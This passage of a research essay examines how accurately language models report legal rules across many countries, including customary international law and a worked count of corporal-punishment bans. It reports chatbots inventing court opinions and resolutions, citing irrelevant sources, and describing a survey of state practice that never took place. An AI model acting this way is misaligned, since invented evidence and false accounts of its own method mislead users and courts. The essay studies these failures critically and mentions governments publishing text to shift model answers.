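*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026), a smaller test, directly compares how well three free models know the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR) and its Saudi counterpart. When asked which article covers a given matter, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR and 7% to 40% for the Saudi law. Asking in Arabic or in English made no consistent difference. The models' own confidence ratings were little help in spotting false citations, for which they averaged 0.91 out of 1.

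Because of usage limits, Alrajeh collected only 372 of 720 planned answers, with just 55 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gap between the two laws is too large for the missing answers to explain. The test is also narrow, because a model may know that Saudi law restricts sending personal data abroad without remembering that the rule is in Article 29.

Some of the Saudi errors came from confusing a statute with the regulations issued under it. Saudi Arabia sets certain deadlines, such as 72 hours to report a data breach, in the regulations. When Alrajeh asked which article of the statute contained such a deadline, the models invented one in six of nine answers. This confusion could make a count of countries with a given rule too high or too low. A model asked which countries have a 72-hour rule "by statute" might wrongly include Saudi Arabia, while one that looked only at statutes would miss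 a rule Saudi companies have to follow.

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep legal systems apart. The researchers wrote 385 sets of facts and asked how the law of China, California and Germany would treat each one. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

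Leading commercial models got 98% to 100% right when asked about one place at a time. When they had to match conclusions to three places, Claude Opus 4.8 got all three right in 87% of cases, compared with 44% for GPT-5.6 and 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The single-place scores are too high because the researchers kept only questions on which three other models had agreed on the answer. The low matching scores are also suspicious. A model that mixed up two places would usually still get the third right, but the published figures imply that GPT-5.6 and Gemini got all three wrong in over 40% of cases. A problem with the answer format could explain this better than legal confusion. Even real mix-ups might not make a consensus report wrong, since swapping the rules of China and Germany doesn't change how many countries have each rule.

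Results from elsewhere in Asia are mixed. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya et al., 2025) found that leading models passed public legal exams in India but did not beat the top human candidate on long written answers. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that older models got wrong 66.9% of the precedents they cited, compared with 14.8% of the laws. Models may therefore be less reliable about rules that come from court decisions than about rules in a code. New benchmarks also cover Thailand (*NitiBench+*, 2026) and Taiwan (*TW-LegalBench*, 2026).

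Africa appears to be the largest gap in coverage. *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025) lists a set of exam questions on Moroccan law, but one North African country can't represent a continent with more than fifty states and a mixture of civil, common, Islamic and customary law.

### How unequal errors change a count

Suppose a model judges whether each of 200 legal systems has a certain rule. Of the 40 well-documented systems, 36 have the rule, so it looks normal to anyone who reads mostly about them. Only 40 of the other 160 have it. The model is right about 95% of the well-documented systems and 70% of the rest. Whenever it is wrong, it reports the familiar rule in a country that lacks it.

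| Legal systems | Number | Really have the rule | Wrongly added | Model's count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well documented | 40 | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| All others | 160 | 40 | 48 | 88 |
| Total | 200 | 76 (38%) | 50 | 126 (63%) |

The model is right about 150 of the 200 systems, but it turns a minority of 38% into a majority of 63%. The direction of the errors matters as much as their number:

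reported share = true share + share wrongly added − share wrongly left out

In the example, the model wrongly adds 25% and leaves out nothing. If it had the same accuracy but were just as likely to be wrong about a system that has the rule as about one that lacks it, it would report the rule in about 98 systems, or 49%. That is no longer a majority, but it is still 11 points too high because more systems lack the rule than have it.

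When a model attributes a familiar rule to countries that lack it, the errors do less harm if most countries have the rule, because they only exaggerate a true majority. The danger is greatest for rules that are common in well-documented countries and rare elsewhere.

The accuracy figures are invented, though 70% is close to the median model's multiple-choice score on Colombian law. It is less clear how often models copy the familiar rule. Copying is plausible because models default to American law when answering in English, but Alrajeh found no sign of it in the article numbers they cited. In 15 answers about rights that the GDPR grants and the Saudi law does not, the models never gave the GDPR's article number. Their wrong citations often pointed to a nearby article of the Saudi law. A model could still attribute a European right to the Saudi law and invent a Saudi article number.

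Researchers could test this with a rule whose adoption has already been counted across countries, such as abolition of the death penalty. They would ask a model about every country on Amnesty International's list, then compare how many countries it wrongly calls abolitionist with how many abolitionist countries it misses. Repeating this with several models would show whether they make the same errors, as they often did on Colombian law.

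Even if a model's accuracy is known, the true share of legal systems with a rule could fall anywhere in a wide range until someone measures whether the model more often misses the rule or wrongly reports it. If a model is right about 75% of legal systems and reports that 63% have a rule, the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 88%. At that accuracy, only a reported share above 75% would guarantee that most systems have the rule.

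## Lawyers' trials of chatbots on customary international law

*Customary international law* is unwritten law that binds states and arises from general state practice accepted as law. Whether a customary rule exists depends on what states in general do and believe, so a chatbot that is wrong about that is also wrong about the law. In most other consensus reports about law, the consensus describes the rules of many countries but doesn't determine them.

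A finding about customary international law can decide whether someone stays in prison. *Finding Customary International Law* (Scoville, 2016) describes a 2012 case in which a US appeals court threw out several foreigners' convictions for trafficking drugs in Panama's waters. The prosecution relied on Congress's power to punish offences against "the law of nations", an old name for custom, and the court concluded that custom does not prohibit drug trafficking.

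### The two elements of custom

The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts, adopted 16 conclusions on how to identify custom. Custom requires a general practice that states accept as law. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*, and they have to look for evidence of it separately from evidence of the practice.

Practice includes what governments, parliaments and courts do and say. It must be "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent". Not every state has to take part, but those that do should represent different regions and interests. The Commission deliberately gave no number or percentage, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has required practice that is "both extensive and virtually uniform". That is much more than the bare majority needed for a claim about "most countries" to be true. In 1951 the court rejected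 a supposed ten-mile rule for bays because some states applied it and others used different limits.

Breaking a rule isn't necessarily evidence that the rule doesn't exist. If a government tortures prisoners but denies it, or claims that an exception applies, its response tends to confirm that torture is illegal.

Acts that states perform out of habit, courtesy or convenience do not show *opinio juris*. Obeying a treaty does not prove it either, since the state may only be keeping a promise. This makes it hard to infer custom from a treaty that nearly every state has joined, because few non-members remain whose behaviour could show that the rule binds everyone. A state that clearly and consistently opposed a rule while it was forming, called a *persistent objector*, is not bound by it.

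A claim about custom therefore needs two counts, one of how states act and one of what they believe the law requires. Of 199 countries, 113 have abolished the death penalty. That supports a claim about most countries, but it does not come close to establishing a customary ban, because dozens of other states execute people and consider it lawful.

### How American judges find custom

Chatbots should not be compared with an ideal lawyer who reads the practice of nearly 200 states, because courts' own methods of identifying custom have been criticized. *The Illusion of Gold-Digging* (2024) notes the accusation that custom is "mere assertion" by courts. *Proving customary norms* (2026) describes international tribunals as applying the two-element test inconsistently, sometimes stressing practice and sometimes *opinio juris*.

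Scoville collected about 120 opinions, published between 2004 and July 2015, in which US federal judges decided whether a customary rule existed or what it covered. The opinions contain more than 250 separate conclusions. For each one, he recorded every source the judge cited, including those the judge rejected.

The judges cited a median of five sources per conclusion. American authorities made up 48% of the citations, mostly earlier federal decisions that the judges had no duty to follow. Another 28% were to treaties, international courts and UN documents, 19% to scholars and other outside experts, and only 4% to foreign governments. In one case about a mine in Papua New Guinea, the judge cited only American decisions in rejecting an alleged customary rule against environmental damage.

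Scoville also checked the sources behind more than seventy of the books, articles and expert briefs that judges had cited, to see whether the scholars had surveyed the world's states. If they had, relying on them would be a sensible shortcut.

| Type of text | Average sources per conclusion | Foreign government sources per conclusion | American share of national government sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
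| Judges' opinions | 7.8 | 0.33 | 89% |
| Books and articles | 16.5 | 3 | 36% |
| Expert briefs | 35 | 7.9 | 41% |

The scholars did better than the judges, but 83% of the national government sources in their books and articles came from the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Western Europe. Two unusually thorough briefs raised the average for briefs considerably. In one, Philip Alston surveyed state practice on summary executions. In the other, Stefan Talmon collected evidence that governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America disagree about what "terrorism" means. The judge in Talmon's case dismissed this evidence and found a customary ban on terrorism.

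Scoville thinks the main cause is practical. No complete database of state practice exists, and a judge researching Russian or Chinese practice would need translators and some understanding of the country's legal system. He also suggests, but did not test, that the false consensus effect may contribute, since American judges work mostly among American lawyers.

The 4% figure somewhat overstates the judges' insularity, because one citation to a treaty can represent a hundred states. Scoville also found that their conclusions mostly agreed with what international lawyers accept. The human baseline is therefore judges who often reach the right conclusion but cite evidence that could not establish it.

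### Should every state count equally?

Even someone with evidence from every state has to decide how much weight to give each one. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of customary humanitarian law, the unwritten rules for armed conflict. It gave the practice of all states equal weight, on the grounds that every state has a legal interest in compliance with these rules. The United States complained that the study gave too little weight to "specially affected" states, whose practice the International Court of Justice had singled out in 1969.

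*Beyond Headcounts* (Stanislau Lashkevich, Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) shows why this choice matters, using the example of reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful attacks meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. A 1977 treaty bans reprisals against civilians, and the Red Cross study presents the ban as customary law. Germany and Canada prohibit such reprisals, and Italy, Egypt and France now do too, after earlier hesitation. But the United States never joined the treaty and maintains that it may carry out reprisals in extreme cases. Britain joined but reserved the right to use them as a last resort.

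Counting states easily makes the ban customary. Lashkevich would give more weight to states with long experience of the relevant kind of warfare that are also open about their legal views, provided that several of them agree. By that standard, the ban is a near-universal trend, but its status as custom remains contested. The same is true of the absolute ban on "widespread, long-term and severe" environmental damage in war, which several nuclear powers resist.

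This describes the disagreement more accurately than a simple count, but the choice of states is questionable. The International Law Commission warns that "specially affected" does not mean powerful. In its example of foreign investment, both the countries that send the money and those that receive it count. By the same logic, countries whose civilians are likely to suffer reprisals are as specially affected as countries whose air forces could carry them out. Giving extra weight to the countries at risk of reprisals too might well restore the Red Cross's conclusion.

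Conduct and belief also differ here. Even the dissenting states have not openly carried out reprisals against civilians in decades, so looking at conduct alone would reveal almost no disagreement.

A chatbot that answers "customary law prohibits reprisals against civilians" has in effect adopted the Red Cross's way of counting, and the user may never learn that there is another. A model would naturally repeat the Red Cross's study because lawyers cite it so often. Articles of War's *Getting it right* warns human lawyers, too, that "The Study says so" cannot end the analysis. The International Law Commission accepts that Red Cross publications can help lawyers find state practice, but does not treat the organisation's own statements as practice.

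### Two experts question two chatbots

In *Large Language Models and International Law* (2025), the American law professors Deeks and Hollis asked the chatbots ChatGPT and Meta AI about customary international law and judged the answers against their own expertise. The questioning took less than forty minutes and produced more than forty pages of text.

The lawyers began with torture, which customary international law clearly prohibits. ChatGPT gave the right answer and backed it with treaties, national laws, court decisions and governments' condemnations of torture elsewhere. It also did well on Nigeria, citing a 2017 Anti-Torture Act and describing problems with enforcing it, and on Malaysia, noting that no specific law bans torture. Its evidence for China was weaker. It cited two cases in which courts had overturned convictions that involved confessions under torture, but they may have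 done so mainly because somebody else had confessed to the crimes.

The death penalty was a harder test, because a model could mistake a trend towards abolition for a rule requiring it. Both chatbots correctly answered that customary international law does not prohibit the death penalty. When Deeks and Hollis suggested treating the countries that still execute people as persistent objectors, ChatGPT rejected the idea, explaining that widespread disagreement is different from a few states objecting to an established rule.

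The chatbots were less reliable about how many states a customary ban would need. ChatGPT suggested 75% to 80% of the world's states, while Meta AI said that "some scholars" put the number at 100 to 120 and others at 50 to 70. The Commission's conclusions support none of these figures. If Meta AI's first range were right, the ban might already exist, although Meta AI had answered that it does not. Meta AI also invented an opinion of the International Court of Justice and a 2019 UN resolution to support its correct conclusion.

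Deeks and Hollis then asked whether custom allows a territorial sea, the coastal waters that a state controls, of fifteen nautical miles. Both chatbots said no and could name states that claimed more. ChatGPT added that the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and the European Union had objected to Peru's claim of 200 miles. Asked for evidence of Australia's objection, it supplied sources showing only that Australia claims twelve miles for itself. When the two lawyers pressed further, ChatGPT replied that there was no such evidence. (This does not prove that Australia never objected, since a chatbot may also retract a true claim when a user challenges it.)

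The most revealing failure concerned state responsibility. If a government directs a militia that attacks a neighbouring country, the government is legally responsible for the attack. ChatGPT stated this rule correctly and explained that courts disagree about how much control the government must have. It then named ten countries as evidence that the principle is "widely accepted across the Global South": South Africa, Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan, Indonesia, Mexico, Brazil, India and the Philippines.

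It offered a single source for all ten countries, six of which are not in Africa. The source was a report from a human rights centre at the University of Pretoria about protecting lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa. The report uses the phrase "effective control" once, in a sentence about preventing violence. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, a non-governmental body's report could at best record state practice, but this one contains no evidence of what any of the ten governments does or believes about the rule.

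For its replacements, ChatGPT paired each country with a regional organisation, such as Egypt with the Arab League, and suggested that the evidence would be in the country's statements there. Deeks and Hollis checked one of these leads, a meeting of the African Union's Peace and Security Council, and found no mention of control or state responsibility. Meta AI answered a similar request with inaccurate citations about self-determination, a different subject.

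### The method it described and the method it used

At the end, Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT how it decided whether something was custom. It gave the textbook answer that it looked for consistent state practice and *opinio juris*, then consulted courts and scholars. In a separate chat, they asked how it worked technically. It answered that it predicted likely words from patterns in its training and was "not independently evaluating evidence" of either element.

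The second answer is closer to the truth, but ChatGPT did not produce either by inspecting its own workings. A user who asks only the legal question will get a reassuring description of a survey that never took place.

Deeks and Hollis point out that critics of custom say much the same about judges. The comparison is fair up to a point, but naming many countries without evidence can mislead a reader more than openly citing one. Although the judge in the Papua New Guinea case did not survey state practice either, anyone who read the footnotes could see that all the sources were American. ChatGPT's list of ten countries looked like the result of a survey, and two specialists had to ask follow-up questions to discover that no evidence supported it.

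### How much the trial can show

The trial shows that a chatbot can reach a correct conclusion about custom and support it with false or irrelevant evidence. It can't show how often this happens, because Deeks and Hollis chose their follow-up questions as they went along and nobody else graded the answers. They call their work an "inaugural" effort and do not claim definitive results.

The choice of rules also makes the conclusions look better than they might for other rules. Textbooks state that custom prohibits torture and how far the territorial sea extends, so a model can answer correctly without knowing anything about the practice of Togo or Indonesia. Rules that no textbook has settled are a harder test. When asked about one less settled question, what happens when a state attaches an impermissible condition on joining a treaty, the two chatbots disagreed over whether the United States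 was a persistent objector, and ChatGPT confused two of the main legal approaches.

The models behind both chatbots are now obsolete. Newer ones probably invent fewer sources, since about 90% of GPT-5.4's citations of Colombian law were correct. But nobody seems to have published a repetition of the trial with current models, so it is not known whether they are equally good at finding what Kenya or the Philippines has said about state responsibility. A useful repetition would set the questions in advance, ask about each state separately and have several lawyers check every source. Alston's survey of summary executions could form part of an answer key.

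### More states consulted, or more states named

Deeks and Hollis had hoped that chatbots would "democratize" the search for custom. Judges and scholars neglect the practice of most states partly because reading the practice of all 200 is too much work, and a model is trained on far more material, in more languages, than any law library holds. Their results give this hope some support, since even one Nigerian statute is more foreign evidence than the judges Scoville studied typically cited for a conclusion. But Deeks and Hollis concluded that chatbots could not yet democratize the search, and suggested that an international institution might build a special model that gives proper weight to primary sources.

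Better software would solve only part of the problem, because many governments do not publish their legal positions and models cannot learn from documents that are unavailable. The International Law Commission recommended that states publish digests of their practice and that the UN put its own evidence of custom into an online database. Such records would also help human researchers.

Deeks and Hollis also feared that chatbots could corrupt international law. Users may accept an output as the law without checking it, a habit psychologists call *automation bias*. Governments and others could also publish large amounts of text to influence a model's answers, which may depend more on how much text supports a claim than on who wrote it. Even without manipulation, the many publications of scholars and campaigners might outweigh the statements of states, which are fewer but legally more important.

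They had no data to prove any of this. The second fear has since become more plausible, because researchers have shown that state media in training text can shift a model's answers about governments. Nobody has yet shown the same effect on answers about a customary rule.

The first fear is more immediate because a busy lawyer could bring it about without anyone intending it. It is also more serious for customary law than for other kinds of law, because official statements and government legal opinions are evidence of *opinio juris*. If lawyers in a foreign ministry copied a chatbot's mistaken rule into an official statement, that statement would be real evidence that their state accepts the rule. Enough such statements, together with matching conduct, could turn the mistake into law.

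It is harder to say when a government is wrong to publish material aimed at chatbots. A state that sets out its legal views so that others will take them into account is doing what the Commission recommends. But if a state repeats its view in a thousand documents, a model may not treat it as the view of only one state. A lawyer can limit this distortion by asking about one state at a time, checking the official source for each, and leaving the entry blank where there is none.

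## Answers built from retrieved sources

Most of the tests so far made models answer from memory. Current chatbots can search the web, so it may no longer matter that a model misremembers a Saudi statute. A model that finds Amnesty International's list, for example, doesn't need to remember any country's death penalty law. But its answer then depends on which sources the search returns, how accurately it reads them and what it does when they disagree. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the answers models give about "most societies" after searching, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

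### Which sources a search returns

In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked three search engines and four models with web access about 1,901 news events from nine countries. They varied the language of the question and the user's location. When a local user asked in the local language, 41.3% of the news outlets returned by the search engines were from the country in question. The models' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries for which every system drew more than half of its outlets from the country itself. This share was generally higher for countries with more registered websites.

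Someone who asks about "most countries" is a foreigner in nearly all of them and often writes in English. When asked in English about events in a single country, all four models drew on a narrower range of outlets than the search engines did. But the study covers news, and its models date from 2024 and 2025. The result may not apply to legal questions, because a search may find an official law database more easily than a local newspaper.

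A better model might not correct a lopsided selection of sources. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that most of the variation in what AI search tools cite arises during retrieval, before the model writes anything. It also mentions early research in which many citations did not support the statements attached to them. Deeks and Hollis found the same fault in ChatGPT's sources on custom.

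A model that answers from retrieved sources cannot report a country's law if no search can find it, however well the model reads. Slaw's *The Limits of AI for Your Foreign and Comparative Legal Research Needs*, a column from February 2025, explains that many countries have never digitised their legal materials, and that governments sometimes remove or censor published material. Even a text that is online may need a translator who knows the legal culture as well as the language. The column recommends asking law librarians, who know whom to contact when a search returns nothing.

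### How accurately models read the texts

In social science, *coding* means reading a text and assigning it to a category, such as "bans the practice" or "does not ban it". Models can do this well. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), the best ones agreed with two expert coders on 87% to 93% of decisions about interview transcripts. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) reviews similar successes with political texts from several countries. But it also lists weak results for languages with little text online, specialised legal reasoning and ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of societies), which many consensus reports need. Translation also made a difference in a test cited by Kerche and colleagues, in which models answered 57.6% of questions correctly from news in several languages and 61.6% when they first received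 English translations.

The closest legal test, in Hariri and Ho's *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025), covers only the United States. It used a Department of Labor survey of unemployment insurance law that takes officials six months and compares the 50 states on more than 101 points. Models were useful for preliminary research but far less accurate than promoters of automated legal simplification had promised. No published study seems to measure how accurately models code statutes or constitutions from many countries. Researchers who need a dataset of laws from many countries use models for a first reading. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), Claude Opus helped extract 471 of 587 legal provisions, and a researcher checked every field against the original source.

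*Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) compared two models with the experts who rate countries' democracy for the V-Dem project. The models mostly agreed with the experts, but when they differed from the experts, each model tended to err in its own consistent direction. The models were also least useful for the countries on which the experts disagreed most.

Misreadings can reverse a majority only if the error rate is larger than the gap between the true share and 50%, even when all the errors lean the same way. If 35% of countries have a ban and a model misreads 13% of the laws, it will report at most 48%. Reading the texts can therefore make a count much more reliable, as long as the texts cover every country.

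### When the sources disagree

Sources on foreign law often conflict because one is out of date or uses a different definition. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) tested how 12 models handle contradictory information. They inserted two contradictory sentences into up to 25,000 words of real news. The two sentences were usually in different languages, chosen from Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish. For example, one sentence named John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band and the other named John Ashwren, and the researchers then asked the models who the singer was.

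Almost every answer gave one name and left out the other. Given 1,000 words of text in two languages, GPT-5.2 did this in all 2,400 cases. The prompt asked for only a name, which discourages mentioning a conflict. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 still gave both names in only 1,113 of 3,000 short cases (37%).

The researchers also swapped the languages of the two sentences to see whether the answer changed. In the longest texts, GPT-5.2's choice followed the language in 649 of 1,200 comparisons (54%), according to the counts in the paper's appendix. The lowest figure for any model was 10%. (The paper says language decided at most about a tenth of cases, but it seems to have divided the count for one language pair by the total for all ten.) Across the 12 models, the clearest pattern was a bias against Russian. With the longest texts there was also a preference for Chinese, and many models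 favoured the language of the question. GPT-5.2 strongly favoured English, picking it in 273 of the 302 comparisons where its choice followed the language and one of the sentences was in English.

If GPT-5.2 treats legal sources the same way, it could answer from an English summary of Turkish law instead of the Turkish statute, without the reader knowing that the two disagreed. The test may exaggerate the danger, because nothing in the text showed which name was right, and the models that can reason before answering used as little reasoning as possible. Östling and Kurfalı cite other work in which leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them. They also cite evidence that models may favor an unreliable source over a credible one if its claim is repeated. A model could therefore report an outdated count that many websites have copied instead of the current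 one.

### A worked check: corporal punishment

The claim "most countries ban corporal punishment of children" can be checked in full, because End Corporal Punishment, an organisation that campaigns for such bans, tracks the law country by country. Its latest entries are from 2025, but its detailed table, *Global progress towards prohibiting all corporal punishment*, dates from June 2024.

The denominator is 199 states. *Global report 2018*, which the same organisation published under its earlier name, the Global Initiative to End All Corporal Punishment of Children, defines them as the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child except the Holy See, plus Kosovo, Taiwan, the United States and Western Sahara. Amnesty International also counts 199 countries, but its list includes Vatican City and leaves out Western Sahara. A model that compared only the totals would miss these differences.

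The answer depends on where the punishment takes place.

| Where the law fully bans it | Countries | Share of 199 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every setting, including the home | 70 | 35% |
| Schools | 137 | 69% |
| Penal institutions (June 2024) | 147 | 74% |
| Sentences for crimes | 170 | 85% |

The claim is true for schools but not for the home. Cuba bans corporal punishment at home but not in schools, which brings the number of countries that ban it at home to 71. The next table lists the countries that ban it everywhere and those that don't ban it in schools. Countries not listed ban it in schools but not everywhere.

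| Region | Full ban in every setting (70, in 2025) | No full ban in schools (63, in June 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | Benin, Cabo Verde, Republic of Congo, Guinea, Kenya, Mauritius, Seychelles, South Africa, South Sudan, Togo, Tunisia, Zambia | Angola, Botswana, Burkina Faso, Central African Republic, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Eswatini, Gambia, Ghana, Liberia, Mauritania, Morocco, Mozambique, Niger, Nigeria, Senegal, Somalia, Tanzania, Western Sahara, Zimbabwe |
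| Americas | Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Honduras, Nicaragua, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay, Venezuela | Antigua and Barbuda, Bahamas, Barbados, Cuba, Dominica, Grenada, Guatemala, Guyana, Jamaica, Panama, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, St Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, United States |
| Asia and Pacific | Israel, Japan, Laos, Mongolia, Nepal, New Zealand, South Korea, Tajikistan, Thailand, Turkmenistan | Australia, Bhutan, Brunei, India, Indonesia, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Malaysia, Maldives, Myanmar, Niue, North Korea, Pakistan, Palau, Palestine, Papua New Guinea, Qatar, Samoa, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Solomon Islands, Sri Lanka, Syria, Timor-Leste, Tuvalu |
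| Europe: Nordic and Baltic | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden | None |
| Europe: west and centre | Austria, Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Switzerland | None |
| Europe: south | Albania, Andorra, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece, Kosovo, Malta, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Portugal, San Marino, Slovenia, Spain | None |
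| Europe: east | Bulgaria, Georgia, Moldova, Romania, Ukraine | None |

Full bans are more common in Europe than elsewhere, so a European sample would overstate how common they are worldwide. The Council of Europe (2024) counted full bans in 34 of its 46 member states, and the Czech Republic and Switzerland have since brought the total to 36 (78%). Of the other 153 states on the list, 34 (22%) have a full ban.

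The June 2024 table marks eight of its 136 school bans as unconfirmed: Burundi, Djibouti, Lesotho, Madagascar, Malawi, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and São Tomé and Príncipe. Another three, in Bangladesh, Canada and Fiji, depend on court rulings that legislators had not fully confirmed. Without these eleven, 125 countries remain, or 63%, which is still "most" but no longer "two thirds". The tracker's current totals also contain a small mistake: 70 states with full bans, 25 committed to one and 105 uncommitted add up to 200.

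A search for dissenting sources turns up Brilliant Maps, a website that lists China and the Philippines as having full bans. According to the tracker End Corporal Punishment, both ban the practice in schools but not at home. The website also lists Scotland, Wales, Jersey and Aruba separately, so its total of 75 is not a count of states. Several governments also disagree with the tracker's classification. Belarus and Morocco have told the UN that they already prohibit all corporal punishment. Italy's highest court ruled against it in 1996, but the tracker leaves Italy out because parliament has not changed the law. None of these disputes comes close to producing a majority of states with a ban at home. Even if all 25 states that have committed to a ban passed one, the total would be 95, five short of a majority.

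Statutes also differ from practice. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026) estimates that 1.2 billion children a year experience corporal punishment at home, and warns that bans do not always reduce it immediately. Studies found that more than 70% of students in Africa and Central America had experienced it at school at some time, although many countries there ban it in schools. Conversely, End Corporal Punishment's *Corporal punishment in schools* reports that at least 33 of the 62 countries without a full school ban have official policies against it in some or all schools. Michigan Public (2026) reports that 15 US states allow corporal punishment in public schools, and that schools recorded almost 32,000 instances in 2021–22.

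The claim about the home is much weaker if we count children instead of countries, because only 15% of the world's children live under a full ban. The tracker has no such figure for schools. India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States are among the exceptions, so the share of children could be well below 69% and might not be a majority. India is especially hard to classify because it bans the practice for pupils aged 6 to 14, but not in religious schools. The right entry for schools is "unknown" until someone adds up the child populations.

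The version that survives is "most countries legally ban corporal punishment in schools". A model that makes this claim should print enough for a reader to repeat the count:

- the result, 137 of 199 states in 2025, with the source and its date;
- how the source chose the 199;
- the counting rule: court rulings count, but partial bans and ministerial policies do not;
- the names of the exceptions and the unconfirmed cases;
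- the results that point the other way, here 70 of 199 for a ban that includes the home;
- what the count leaves out, such as how often teachers still hit pupils.

For a casual question, the first item and a link to the rest would be enough. The country names matter most for checking the answer, because a teacher in Lesotho could correct the entry for Lesotho but couldn't check a figure like "69%".
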